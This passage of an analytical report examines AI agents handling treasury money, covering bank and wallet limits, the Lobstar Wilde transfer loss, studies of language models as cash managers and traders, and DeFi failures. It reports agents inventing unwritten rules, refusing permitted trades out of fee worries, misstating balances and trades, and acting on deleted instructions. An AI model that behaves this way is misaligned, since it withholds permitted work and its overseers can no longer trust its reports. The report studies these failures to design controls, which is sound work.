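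Agents that follow fixed rules can act quickly. In one case, an agent rebalanced a vault about 45 seconds after a deposit of roughly $1 million. In another, lending markets for EURC, a euro stablecoin, were short of cash, and borrowers had taken more than 97% of the deposits in one market. kpk's exit agent made about 19% of its vault's assets available for withdrawal within seconds, while comparable vaults run by hand stayed stuck for hours. The report gives kpk's side, and leaving quickly comes partly at other depositors' expense, since the first one out takes cash that the next one wanted. These cases suggest that a company may not need a language model for a decision as simple as leaving a crowded market, though they are not evidence about language models themselves.

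### Banks, wallets and the second signature

Banks offer older versions of most of these controls. An account mandate is the company's formal instruction to its bank about who may operate an account and up to what amount, and is separate from the agent's mandate. Under dual approval, one user enters a payment and another releases it. The bank can also enforce the company's list of approved payees.

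Together these can come close to Spark's design. The $50 million company could give the agent its own user identity at the bank, with permission to pay only the four government funds and the company's other accounts, up to $5 million a day. A hijacked agent could then move money among those funds and accounts, but couldn't send it to anyone else.

Companies can undo this protection by giving the agent too much access. If the agent uses the treasurer's login, the bank will apply the treasurer's limits to it. If it has the logins of both the person who enters payments and the person who releases them, it can approve its own payments. An agent with administrator rights can often add payees. The company should also test every channel, because a limit that works on the bank's website may not apply to orders that software sends directly.

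Daily limits have a smaller gap. If a $5 million limit resets at midnight, an agent can send $10 million in a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. With a maximum of $5 million and a refill of $5 million a day, Spark's formula also allows $10 million over 24 hours, but only slightly more than $5 million within a few minutes.

For on-chain money, a wallet policy enforces many of the limits a bank would. The wallet's software signs a transaction only if the policy permits the address, amount and function. Some policies run on a wallet provider's servers, and others, like kpk's, run in a smart contract. Either kind is a hard limit as long as the agent can't change the policy and has no copy of the key. A policy on a server also depends on the provider's security.

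| Arrangement | Who gives daily instructions | Who sets the limits | What a hijacked instructing account could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | Planning software, through the relayer | Governance vote | Move money among approved venues at a limited rate and lose some of it to bad prices |
| Morpho | Allocator, often a bot | Curator, with a delay on increases | Fill the riskiest approved markets up to their caps |
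| kpk | Fixed-rule programs | Separate council | Make permitted moves at the wrong time |
| Bank account with a payee list | Agent with its own user identity | Company's signatories | Shift money among the company's own accounts and funds |

Requiring a second signature helps only if the second person can see what they are signing. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to approve each transaction. The thieves had compromised the web interface of the wallet's supplier, so the signers saw what looked like a routine transaction while they were approving a change to the contract that held the money. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) reports that the contract had passed an audit but the approval interface had not been audited. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) attributes the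 theft partly to too little independent checking of the transaction before approval.

An AI agent can cause the same problem without any hacking if it writes the summary that both approvers read, because any mistake in the summary reaches both of them. The approval screen should take the payee and amount from the order itself, and at least one approver should use a device or system that the agent can't write to.

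### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

A loss in February 2026 shows what can happen when nothing outside the model checks a transfer. Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with a social media account and a crypto wallet, built for speculation and entertainment. Its operator, pashpashpash, described the accident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He had put $50,000 in the wallet. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after Lobstar Wilde and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who begged it for money.

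After a crash, the operator had to start a new session. The agent read its old conversations and picked up the habit again, but it had lost the information that it already owned about 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for roughly $320 to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth, checked its balance afterwards, treated the whole 52 million as its new purchase and sent him all of it.

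The operator put the loss at about $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* identifies him as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. It values the tokens at about $441,000 but reports that the recipient sold them for only around $40,000. The market was too thin to absorb so many at once, so $40,000 is probably closer to what the agent could have raised by selling them.

According to SolanaFloor, Pash had told the agent to make no mistakes, but neither account mentions a limit in the wallet. A list of approved payees would have blocked all of the agent's gifts, because they went to strangers. A cap of $500 per transfer would have allowed its usual gifts and blocked the one that was more than a thousand times too large. The wallet would have needed a token price from a source the agent couldn't alter to enforce a cap in dollars, or the cap could have been set in tokens. The wallet should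 also have rejected the order rather than reducing it to the cap. Reducing it would have sent the stranger $500 and given the agent no reason to check its balance again.

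## How agents handle money in tests and in live use

It takes more than one accident to learn how often agents misjudge a balance, or what other mistakes a treasury should expect. Researchers have therefore tested language models on simulated cash decisions, and one laboratory has published records of thousands of agents trading at once. The trading records are far larger than the cash experiments but further from treasury work, because a treasurer's main job is to have enough cash when payments are due rather than to outguess a market.

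### Three decisions at a payment desk

Aldasoro and Desai asked o3, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before it answers, to act as a bank's cash manager. In their first scenario, the bank has $10 and two $1 payments to send, and it may need to make an urgent $10 payment in the next period. In all ten runs, each in a fresh chat, the model held back both small payments to keep the full $10. It made the same choice when they replaced "urgent" with words such as "important" and when they scaled the amounts up to billions.

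The second scenario adds an expected receipt. The bank has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment next. The model sent the $1 payment and held the $2 payment in nine runs out of ten, and held both in the other. Aldasoro and Desai note that the usual answer wasn't fully optimal. Sending either payment alone leaves the bank short only if the $2 receipt doesn't arrive and the urgent payment comes up, which has a 5% chance. The model could therefore have sent the $2 payment instead at the same risk of a shortfall, though the shortfall would have been $2 rather than $1.

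In the third scenario, the bank decides at the start how much money to set aside, at a cost of 1.5%. It owes $5 in the first period and has a 90% chance of owing an urgent $10 in the second. In each period it has a 99% chance of receiving $5. Delay costs 1% on the first payment and 1.5% on the second, and borrowing at the end costs more than setting money aside at the start. The model set aside $5 in eight runs out of ten and more in the rest.

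On those costs, $5 is the cheapest choice, but the model reached it through bad arithmetic. In the published summary of its reasoning, it put the chance that missing receipts would force it to borrow at 0.045%. The bank will be short if the urgent payment comes and at least one of the two receipts fails. The chance of that is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%, which is about 40 times the model's estimate.

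Agreement in 10, 9 and 8 runs out of 10 is encouraging, but ten runs is a small sample. Even a model that gave the same answer all ten times could, at the usual 95% confidence level, deviate up to 26% of the time. For a daily decision, that could mean one odd answer a week.

### Caution at a 1% chance

Aldasoro and Desai also varied the chance of the urgent payment in the first scenario, but this hardly changed the model's decisions. Even when the chance was 1%, the model held back both $1 payments in all ten runs.

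Whether that is prudent depends on what delay costs. Let p be the chance of the urgent payment, d the cost of delaying a dollar of ordinary payments, and u the cost of delaying a dollar of the urgent one. Holding the small payments costs 2d for certain. Sending them leaves $8, which can't cover the urgent payment, so it costs 10u with probability p. Holding is cheaper when 10pu is greater than 2d, or:

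u/d > 1/(5p)

| Chance of the urgent payment | Runs (of 10) in which the model held both small payments | How many times costlier urgent delay must be to justify holding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 2 |
| 5% | 10 | 4 |
| 1% | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 40 |
| 0.25% | 9 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 200 |

The prompt gave no costs, so the model could have assumed that missing an urgent payment would be disastrous, as it is for some bank payments. But the costs in the third scenario were 1% and 1.5%, a ratio of only 1.5. At that ratio, the model should have sent the small payments whenever the chance of an urgent payment was below about 13%.

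Aldasoro and Desai read the results as a clear precautionary motive. Insensitivity to probability seems at least as likely, because the model gave the same answer across a hundredfold range of probabilities and began to vary its answer only below 0.5%. A test could distinguish the two explanations by stating both costs in the prompt and checking whether the model switches near the break-even point. The difference matters to the machinery maker, whose agent might hold back $7 million from suppliers because of a remote chance of another bill, running up late fees while the delays looked careful in the records.

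Aldasoro and Desai then gave ChatGPT's agent mode, running on GPT-5, an online form of multiple-choice questions to complete by itself. Some questions tested how it responded to suspicious orders, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human help with these, but the form listed "verify" and "flag" among the possible answers, whereas an agent reading a real payment queue has to notice the problem unprompted. They also repeated key scenarios on GPT-5 and got results consistent with o3's.

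### Eleven simulated years as finance chief

A payment-desk scenario ends after one decision, so it can't show whether an agent keeps monitoring a slow decline. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting 11 newer models in charge of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, and a run ends as soon as its cash falls below zero.

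Each month the agent can take one of three actions: close the books to produce accurate accounts, ask for funding, or do nothing. Funding takes one to six months to arrive and covers only 70–100% of the request, so the agent needs to ask well before cash runs out. It can also look up its balance, old accounts, market conditions and a cash-flow projection, up to 20 times a month. Han and colleagues removed names and dates from the underlying economic data so that the models couldn't recognise a past recession. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) conclude in *The Self-Driving Portfolio* that nobody can completely test an agent on historical data, because language models have learned from records of past markets.

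Han and colleagues report that only 16% of the runs survived, although the 11 models' individual survival rates average 19%. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and ran out of cash in every run, after 43 months on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro survived half of its runs. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, kept ordering forecasts but never closed the books. It survived one run in five, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B survived four in five.

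The two finance professionals who played the same simulation both survived. They closed the books in 94% of months, looked things up far less often than most of the models, and built up more than $150 million in cash before the economy worsened. Most of the failed runs ended when the downturn came, between months 40 and 60.

The ranking of the models deserves little weight because, with five runs each, a lead as large as the small Qwen model's would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally good. The human scores may also overstate how well people would normally do. The two professionals' stated experience matches that of the two experts who checked the simulator, so they may have known its rules. The scoring also counts money raised by selling shares toward the company's final value but deducts nothing for the ownership given up, which makes hoarding cash look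 better than it would to real shareholders.

GPT-5.4's passivity is harder to explain away, because it gathered information in the first month and then relied on old figures as it let the cash run out. A treasurer who worries only about reckless agents could miss this kind of failure, since an agent that does nothing never breaks a spending limit. An alarm that goes off when forecast cash falls below a fixed level would catch it.

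### 3,505 vaults and a badly placed sentence

Agents with real money have left a much larger record. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the DX Research Group ran DX Terminal Pro, a trading event in which 3,505 people each funded a vault with ether. An agent in each vault then traded 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them that people buy as a joke or a gamble. All the agents used the same Qwen model, and each trade cost 2.3% in fees. Owners could write instructions and set five sliders, such as trading activity and trade size, but couldn't pick the trades. The vault's contract let the agent swap permitted tokens but not withdraw funds.

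In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, the group's researchers, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), describe rewriting the agents' prompt 24 times before the launch. They tested versions of it on groups of about 2,000 agents and on 3,000 replayed situations, and found five types of failure.

| Failure | What the agents did | Change to the prompt | Result in tests |
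|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules | Justified sales by citing rules nobody had written, such as "Rule A" | Removed law-like wording and told agents that past decisions set no precedent | From 57% to 3% of sell decisions |
| Fee paralysis | Refused to trade after reading about the fee and before looking at the market | Put the fee beside typical daily price moves of 10–50% | From 32.5% to under 10% of decisions to wait |
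| Misread payout | Sold a collapsing token although its holders were due compensation | Explained the payout before the price fall | Share of capital invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |
| Soft numbers read as rules | Traded less at the highest activity setting than at the middle one | Replaced percentages with comparisons | Activity rose with the setting again |
| Trading by the clock | Treated the time since the last trade as a reason to act | Banned fixed rhythms and trimmed the agents' memory | Less common, with no figure given |

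The fee problem came largely from the position of one sentence in the prompt. When "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, agents mentioned fees in 3% of their recorded reasoning. After the researchers moved it to the first paragraph, keeping the model and the sentence's wording the same, the share rose to 74%. The revised prompt also added percentages for how often agents should wait, which may explain some of the increase, but the move probably explains most of it because those percentages had nothing to do with fees.

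An agent managing a treasury could also mistake a limit for a target. Some agents told to "allocate up to 33%" traded repeatedly to get back to 33%, paying fees each time. An agent told to put up to 20% in any one fund might likewise fill five funds to 20% each. It would stay within the exposure cap, but it would be basing its allocations on a number meant only as an upper limit.

The prompt changes worked less well in live trading than in the tests. A follow-up study, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports fabricated claims in 13.3% of live trades at first and 6.1% after three weeks, and in 41–54% of the agents' decisions to wait. These figures may count a wider range of fabrications than the test figure of 3%, but they are a reason not to treat the problem as solved.

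The sliders, by contrast, continued to affect how agents traded. Agents at the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of their turns and those at the highest in 16.8%. Agents at the smallest trade-size setting spent about 2% of their available ether at a time and those at the largest about 95%. Owners who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as owners who asked their agent to pick winners. But owners chose their own instructions, and people who write precise ones may be better traders anyway.

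DX Terminal Pro also produced a real example of agents acting together, which economists had mostly warned about or simulated. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. They couldn't communicate, but they read the same prices, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. Yet 93% of all trades fell in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. All the agents used the same model and differed only in their settings, holdings and instructions. Companies that use the same model under different mandates may therefore not all make the same trade at once, except when one signal dominates what their agents read.

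Only 16% of vaults made a profit, and the median vault ended with about 49% of what its owner had put in. A 2.3% fee on every trade would hurt any frequent trader's returns, and most memecoins lose most of their value, so these losses are very weak evidence of how an agent would handle a money market fund.

### Five times leverage, calm or stormy

The follow-up study also covers a second group of agents that the laboratory ran from June to August 2026. These agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and let traders take a position several times larger than the money they put up. Most accounts were simulated, with $10,000 of pretend money and live prices, and only a few users traded real money.

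Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had been moving when the agent bought. Prices moved 5.7 times as much in the most volatile group as in the calmest. Median leverage was 5.0 in every group, and at that leverage a 10% fall costs a trader half the stake. To keep its risk constant, an agent would have had to cut its leverage from 5 in the calmest group to about 0.9 in the most volatile. The agents did not adjust for volatility, and the amounts they traded were if anything larger in more volatile markets. The exchange forcibly closed 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile, and the median result worsened from a loss of 0.11% to a loss of 0.98%.

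The agents' leverage depended mostly on their settings. Each step on the risk slider raised it by about 0.4, and when users named a figure in their instructions, the agents stayed close to it. Most liquidations came from one combination of settings. Agents told to follow momentum (buying whatever has been rising) and set to the highest trading frequency held about 11% of positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations (62%). About 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with about 1.4% of all other positions. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings were liquidated. Anyone reviewing the settings could have identified that combination as aggressive before trading began.

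Asking agents to think about the danger didn't help. Barton and colleagues asked them to work out, before buying, how far the price could move before the exchange would close the position. Agents did so in 45% of purchases but chose the same position sizes. The positions for which they stated this limit ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest. Stating the limit probably didn't cause the difference, since agents seem to have done it mainly when they were already planning something aggressive. But writing "this leaves $2 million above the liquidity floor" may likewise not change what an agent does, so software still has to check the balance.

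Barton and colleagues compared the agents' own results with those from a fixed rule that automatically sells a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule improved results by an average of 39 basis points per position (95% range about 21 to 57), and around 60% of that improvement came from avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the positions profitable overall.

Simulation skews these numbers in both directions. The simulated accounts always traded at the displayed price, but in a falling market, a real automatic sale under the rule would often get less than that. They also liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have, so real losses from high leverage would have come sooner and been larger.

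Treasuries seldom need to sell a fund holding after a 2% loss, but the exit rule sometimes failed in a way that could affect them too. The agent placed each purchase and its exit as separate orders, so a purchase could go through without its exit. In one 48-hour period, this left 24 of 35 new positions unprotected because the system had reached its quota for automatic orders. Similarly, if a company's agent invests Friday's wage money overnight, the bank could accept the investment but reject the instruction that brings the money back. To prevent this, the bank should accept both instructions or reject both.

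Two smaller findings concern what agents read. The agents saw a short list of the day's biggest movers, and they bought the third-ranked asset, which was on the list, about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't. So a treasury that shows its agent only the three highest-yielding funds has already made much of the decision. One agent also acted on old instructions, opening 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted. It was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

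### Whether the choice of model matters

Barton and colleagues tested which of three models, Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7, handles money best. They replayed 416 recorded trading situations to the models and measured how far each fell short of the best achievable result. The average shortfall ranged from 263.3 to 264.4 basis points, with no significant differences between the models.

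That result doesn't show that the models are equally good at other tasks. When the researchers made them choose a trade, their choices ranked almost exactly where random picks would, so the test had no skill to compare. Treasury work often involves questions with right answers, such as whether the account will cover Friday's wages, and models could differ widely on those.

The same replay did show a large difference in consistency. When given the same situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and the Qwen models in roughly 90–95%. The changes had no measurable effect on results, and a vague trading strategy can allow several reasonable choices. Such changes would still be a nuisance in a treasury, where an auditor may ask why the agent chose different funds under identical conditions.

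The models also differed in price. Running the full set of situations cost $8.25 with the cheaper Qwen model and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5, or about 2 cents and 49 cents a decision. At one decision every working day, that is $5 or $122 a year, too little to matter. An on-chain agent that reconsiders its position every five minutes would cost about $2,100 or $51,000 a year. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* that evaluations should test whether an agent's decisions earn back such costs. If the five-minute agent earned an extra 0.1% a year on a $1 million deposit, the $1,000 gain would not cover the cost of either model.

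In Alpha Arena, a public trading contest, six models each traded crypto derivatives with $10,000 of real money from 18 October to 4 November 2025. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1 took the top two places with profits and GPT-5 came last, according to DataFunTalk's *Can LLMs Trade Crypto Profitably?*. GPT-5 lost 63%, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*. The University of Hong Kong later had ten families of models trade on live currency markets under identical conditions. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* reports that Qwen again did best, gaining 9.9%, while DeepSeek came last, losing 15.1%. The university found that neither trading more nor taking more risk reliably brought higher returns.

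DeepSeek's fall from the top two to the bottom is what we would expect if luck decides much of the ranking. Barton and colleagues measured the effect of luck and found that groups of agents with identical prompts ended about $3,500 apart, and that shifting one strategy's schedule by 15 minutes turned a gain of $21 into a loss of $88. A contest that runs each model only once can't separate luck from judgement.

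Models differ more clearly in how well they keep track of their own actions. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models trade ten Chinese shares in simulated accounts at live prices from March to June 2026, and compared each agent's report with its orders, its account and the information it had at the time. At 73% of the points where an agent traded, at least one of eight checks failed or couldn't be completed. The rate ranged from 52% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

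Most of those gaps involved evidence, such as justifying a purchase with a company's rising revenue while ignoring its large losses. Many human traders would fail such a strict standard. The account errors are more worrying for a treasury. Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated its holdings, costs, profits or available cash, or made claims about them that the researchers couldn't verify, at 49% of its trading points. Qwen3 235B described trades that differed from those in its account at 25% of its trading points. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return, 10.8%, but had gaps at 68% of its trading points. GPT-5.1 made no trades in 246 opportunities, similar to GPT-5.4's inactivity in the lending simulation.

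The software around the model may matter more than the model. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) cites a trading benchmark in which tools, memory and teamwork between agents affected profits more than the choice of model. That fits the DX record, where moving a sentence changed the agents' reasoning more than changing the model seems to have changed their results.

### Stablecoin yield

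There is little evidence on how agents earn interest on stablecoins, the job closest to on-chain treasury work, even though much of this activity is public. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent investment-agent projects, including two yield services, Giza and Axal. Giza reported 30,000 agents managing $6.9 million in November 2025, or about $230 per agent. Yu and colleagues couldn't trace either service's activity well enough to check it, because the money sits in users' separate wallets. Even for projects with public addresses, they couldn't tell whether software or a person had started a transaction.

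In *will agents take over defi*, the crypto investor DWF Labs reports that Giza's stablecoin agent, ARMA, yields more than 9.75% a year on USDC and has more than $19 million under management. DWF Labs says ARMA earns more than ordinary lending on Aave or Morpho even after fees, but warns that such agents are still unproven with large sums. The yield may reflect riskier markets, and it may not come from a language model's decisions. In a survey from the second quarter of 2026, the technology vendor Cambrian found that the products with the most money still used fixed rules to allocate it, and used language models mainly for searching, analysis and talking to users.

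A better test is under way at Dialectic, an on-chain asset manager. Its announcement, *Introducing DeFi Bench*, describes a contest in which eight models manage equal amounts of real USDC across Aave, Morpho, Curve and Fluid. Each model plays a risk researcher, a trader and an investment committee, and the trader makes a new decision every eight hours. A smart contract blocks any action outside an approved list. The announcement contains no results, and Dialectic has an interest in the outcome because it sells similar services and uses the same contract system for its own funds.

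The contest's instructions could also encourage the models to take more risk for higher yields, because each model is told to maximise the value of its portfolio by the end and is shown what its rivals hold. A short contest will probably end before any risky market fails, so the results would be useful to a treasurer only if they included the risks each model took and covered at least one bad month.

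### What carries over to treasury work

Errors that come from how models read text are the most likely to carry over from memecoin trading to treasury work, because a treasury agent also works from a long prompt of rules, balances and past decisions. It could also give one sentence too much weight or keep following an instruction that has been deleted. Both errors are easy to test for. A company can shuffle the paragraphs of its mandate and see whether the agent's allocations change, or raise the liquidity floor from $15 million to $20 million and check a week later that the agent is using the new one.

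Agents will probably also misreport their accounts in live use. The agents in AStockArena misstated their balances even though they could look them up, so a treasurer should take the morning's cash figure from the bank, never from the agent's summary.

It is less clear whether a treasury agent would ignore market conditions. A treasury that bans borrowing has no leverage to misjudge, but its agent could treat a 60% allocation to a prime fund as fixed in the same way, and keep it while the banks behind the fund get into trouble. The trading record can't show whether this would happen, because those agents had an explicit risk setting to follow. A test that gives an agent worsening news about the fund would show it.

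The trading losses, the size of the gain from automatic exits and the contest rankings depend on high fees, leverage and volatile prices, so they don't carry over to a government money market fund, which has almost none of these. The finding that models perform alike doesn't carry over either, for the reasons already given. None of these studies included the newest models of late 2026, which may avoid some of the errors.

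A company therefore has to test its own agent, and finding rare mistakes takes many tests. If an agent makes no serious error in 60 trial days, its true error rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 decisions without a serious error, or 12 years of working days at one decision a day. The company could instead simulate 3,000 mornings in an afternoon for $60 to $1,500 at the replay's prices, but this would test the agent only on problems that someone had thought to include.

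## How money is lost without breaking a limit

An agent that got all 3,000 simulated mornings right could still lose money on the first real one, because an approved investment can fail even when the agent follows every rule. In *When the Peg Breaks*, Li and Xu (2026) studied 15 cases from August 2023 to August 2026 in which a token that was supposed to hold a fixed value fell, while lending markets kept pricing it too high. Losses totaled $686.8 million, 66% of which fell on lenders who had never owned the token.

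### Stream Finance: an approved market fails

Stream Finance issued xUSD, a dollar token whose value was supposed to rise as Stream's trading strategies earned money. Stream promised yields of 18% on $382 million of assets, according to CoinShares' *The xUSD collapse*. A treasury too cautious to buy xUSD could still have lent USDC through a vault to borrowers who pledged xUSD as collateral.

Protos' *Stream Finance halts withdrawals after $93M loss, xUSD depegs 75%* describes how people began in late October 2025 to question the yields on xUSD and similar products, which often depended on projects borrowing and lending each other's tokens. On 3 November thieves took $128 million from Balancer, an on-chain exchange. The Defiant reports that this set off a rush to withdraw from Stream. The next day Stream disclosed that an outside fund manager had lost about $93 million, and it suspended withdrawals.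 xUSD fell from about $1.27 to about 30 cents that day, and its lowest price was 6 cents.

Stream's $93 million loss was about a quarter of its $382 million in assets, but 58% of the $160 million that CoinShares says users had locked in it. Lenders then lost more than Stream itself had lost. Li and Xu estimate total losses on the blockchain at $256.4 million, including $229.3 million for depositors in lending markets and $25.6 million for xUSD holders. The Defiant reported an early count of $285 million, which measured debts owed to lenders rather than final losses. Another study found only $7.6 million, but Li and Xu show that it left out most of the markets involved.

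Lenders lost so much because many of these markets used a fixed price for xUSD. Let p̂ be the price the market uses, p the real price, and λ the share of the collateral's stated value that a borrower may draw. For each token pledged, the market lends up to λp̂. If the borrower never repays, the lenders are left with a token worth p, so for each dollar lent they lose:

1 − p/(λp̂)

If a lending market values a token at $1 and lends 86 cents against it, lenders lose 65 cents of every dollar lent when the token's real price falls to 30 cents. Nobody liquidates the loan in time because the market still records the collateral as worth $1.

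The vaults' exposure caps were in force throughout but made almost no difference. Li and Xu found that Morpho's markets had no cap on collateral and that the vaults' own caps were higher than the cash available to borrow. In *DeFi's Contagion Loop*, Chaos Labs, which sells risk management and so has an interest in the conclusion, faults curators for being slow to lower caps or remove these tokens as the risks grew. It also reports that Elixir, which issued another dollar token, had about 65% of that token's backing in Stream. A treasury could have avoided xUSD and still lost money through Elixir. Stream didn't publish what backed xUSD, so the only suitable limit would have been a small shared cap on everything with unknown backing.

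The warning also came too late for some lenders. On the Plume blockchain, an address linked to the protocol borrowed $32 million from one market, most heavily about 11 days before the price fell. That market had no cash left for withdrawals a week before the fall, around when the first public doubts appeared.

Li and Xu counted $26.3 million of new deposits during the collapse into markets that were already fully lent out. They don't say how much of that money software moved, but rates of up to 56% a year would attract any agent seeking the best yield. Some vaults also let anyone trigger a transfer of idle cash into a market that is short of it, within the curator's caps. When the stablecoin USR failed in March 2026, 93% of the $9.07 million that borrowers took came from cash that hadn't been in those markets a day or so earlier. An agent should treat a fully lent market as closed to new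 deposits, whatever rate it offers.

The agent may not detect the loss. The Plume market's books now show $1.12 billion of debt, of which $1.05 billion is interest that nobody will pay. An agent that took its balance from those books would report a high return. A loss trigger therefore needs a price from outside the market.

A lower cap can limit losses. When USR failed, one of Gauntlet's vaults held $118.9 million, and its caps on markets that priced USR at a dollar totaled $25 million. A depositor could have worked out beforehand that at most 21% of the vault was exposed, and the vault lost 1.4%.

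### Aave, March 2026: a wrong price

A price that is too high hurts lenders, as with xUSD, while one that is too low hurts borrowers. On Aave, a large on-chain lending market, many borrowers pledge wstETH, a token that represents ether earning rewards for helping to run Ethereum. Its value in ether rises slowly. To stop anyone from inflating it, Aave caps the exchange rate it will accept:

cap = reference rate + growth per second × seconds since the reference date

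An automated program run by Chaos Labs made its first update to this cap on 10 March 2026, about two hours after Aave's governance authorised the program. According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), the program tried to raise the reference rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the correct rate seven days earlier. But the contract allowed a rise of only 3% every three days, so the reference rate rose only to 1.1919. The contract didn't limit changes to the reference date, which moved to seven days earlier as planned. The formula then added a week's growth to a reference rate that was too low, giving a cap of 1.1939 when the true exchange rate was about 1.229. As a result, Aave undervalued wstETH by about 2.85%.

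That was enough to liquidate borrowers who were close to their limits. Suppose someone owed $935,000 against $1 million of wstETH, with a limit of 95% of the collateral's value. Aave would suddenly have valued the collateral at $971,500 and reduced the limit to about $923,000.

Liquidation bots started in the same block as the update and carried out 47 liquidations over two minutes, repaying $26.6 million of debt and taking $27.6 million of collateral. Aave's lenders lost nothing, but LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) puts the borrowers' loss at about $1.03 million, rather than the $26 million figure used in news reports. About $761,000 of the borrowers' loss was extra collateral that liquidators received because of the wrong price, and $267,000 was the bonus they earn on every liquidation.

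The wrong price stayed in place for just over four hours, but the damage had occurred before a person could have read an alert. Rekt's *Aave* notes that nobody reviewed the update before it took effect. LlamaRisk's reply to the *Post-Mortem* (2026) argues that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have caught the error, and that outsiders can't inspect the program's code. LlamaRisk was also asking for the power to co-sign such updates, but its point about the trial run is hard to dispute, since the same inputs would have produced the same wrong cap. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the system.

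The 3% limit worked as written, but it helped cause the loss by blocking only half of an update whose two parts needed to be applied together. The contract should have rejected the whole update. Neither company describes the program as a language model, so the case is evidence about how automatic limits interact, not about an AI agent's judgement.

An accurate market price can also cause losses. In March 2023 USDC fell to about 88 cents, and Aave's oracle reported the fall. Borrowers lost collateral at a price that soon recovered, while lenders had only about $300,000 of bad debt. In the USR case, many markets kept the price at a dollar, which spared borrowers from liquidation but cost lenders $8.55 million. A treasury that only lends should therefore prefer markets whose oracle follows the market price. It would still risk losses if trading became too thin for anyone to sell the collateral.

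Wrong data can also be deliberate, and even perfect reasoning won't help an agent that starts from a false number. Bankless (2026) notes that stolen access keys for a data service could let an attacker influence what an agent does next. A validator can compare two independent sources and stop new transactions when they differ by more than, say, 1%. This check would have caught the wstETH error. It will sometimes stop the agent when the sources differ for innocent reasons, but that costs a treasury very little.

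### KelpDAO and Aave, April 2026: money that nobody could withdraw

KelpDAO issues rsETH, another token that represents ether earning rewards. On 18 April 2026, at 17:35 UTC, a thief used a forged message to make the bridge that carries rsETH between blockchains release 116,500 tokens. Only one verifier had to approve the message. The thief pledged 89,567 of the tokens as collateral on Aave and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all in WETH, a token version of ether, according to Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026).

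Aave's cap on rsETH held. Li and Xu found that the thief's deposits filled it on Ethereum 15 minutes after the theft, which stopped further borrowing there. But Aave had set the cap at 530,000 tokens, about 84% of all rsETH, so it allowed a huge loss before it took effect. The thief also used Aave on Arbitrum, a separate blockchain with its own limits. Aave's emergency guardians began freezing rsETH at about 19:00.

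People who had lent WETH on Aave now faced a loss on a token they had never chosen. Aave's service providers estimated the loss at $123.7 million if KelpDAO spread the damage over all rsETH, or $230.1 million if it confined the damage to the copies on other blockchains. In the second case, WETH lenders on Ethereum would lose nothing, while those on the blockchain Mantle would lose 71%. Li and Xu found that Aave still had a $195.3 million deficit on its books on 10 September.

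Lenders of USDC and USDT had a different problem. Their borrowers were mostly sound, but the cash ran out. *KelpDAO Postmortem* (2026) gives figures for Aave on Ethereum:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 April, before the theft | About 79% of USDC and USDT deposits are on loan, leaving $665 million and $943 million available |
| 18 April, 19:00 | The rate for borrowing WETH jumps from 2.3% to 8.35% |
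| 19 April, 04:00–05:00 | Borrowing rates for USDT and then USDC reach their 14% ceiling |
| 19 April | All WETH deposits are on loan |
| 20 April | All USDC and USDT deposits are on loan |
| End of April | About 94% of USDC and USDT deposits are on loan; WETH is still at 100% |

A treasurer had about 11 hours, most of them on a Saturday night, to be sure of withdrawing. After that, the treasurer had to wait for a borrower to repay or someone to make a new deposit, and compete with everyone else for the funds. The Aave report lists less than $20 of idle WETH on each of five blockchains.

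Higher interest rates are supposed to bring cash back by making borrowers repay, but this happened slowly because many borrowers were using WETH or stablecoins to build leveraged positions and had to unwind those first. The automatic liquidators didn't act on loans backed by rsETH, because Aave valued rsETH at KelpDAO's own exchange rate, which didn't change even when the market price was 19% below its normal level. That prevented a wave of forced sales, but it also meant that Aave's records showed no bad debt while people were arguing about how to share it.

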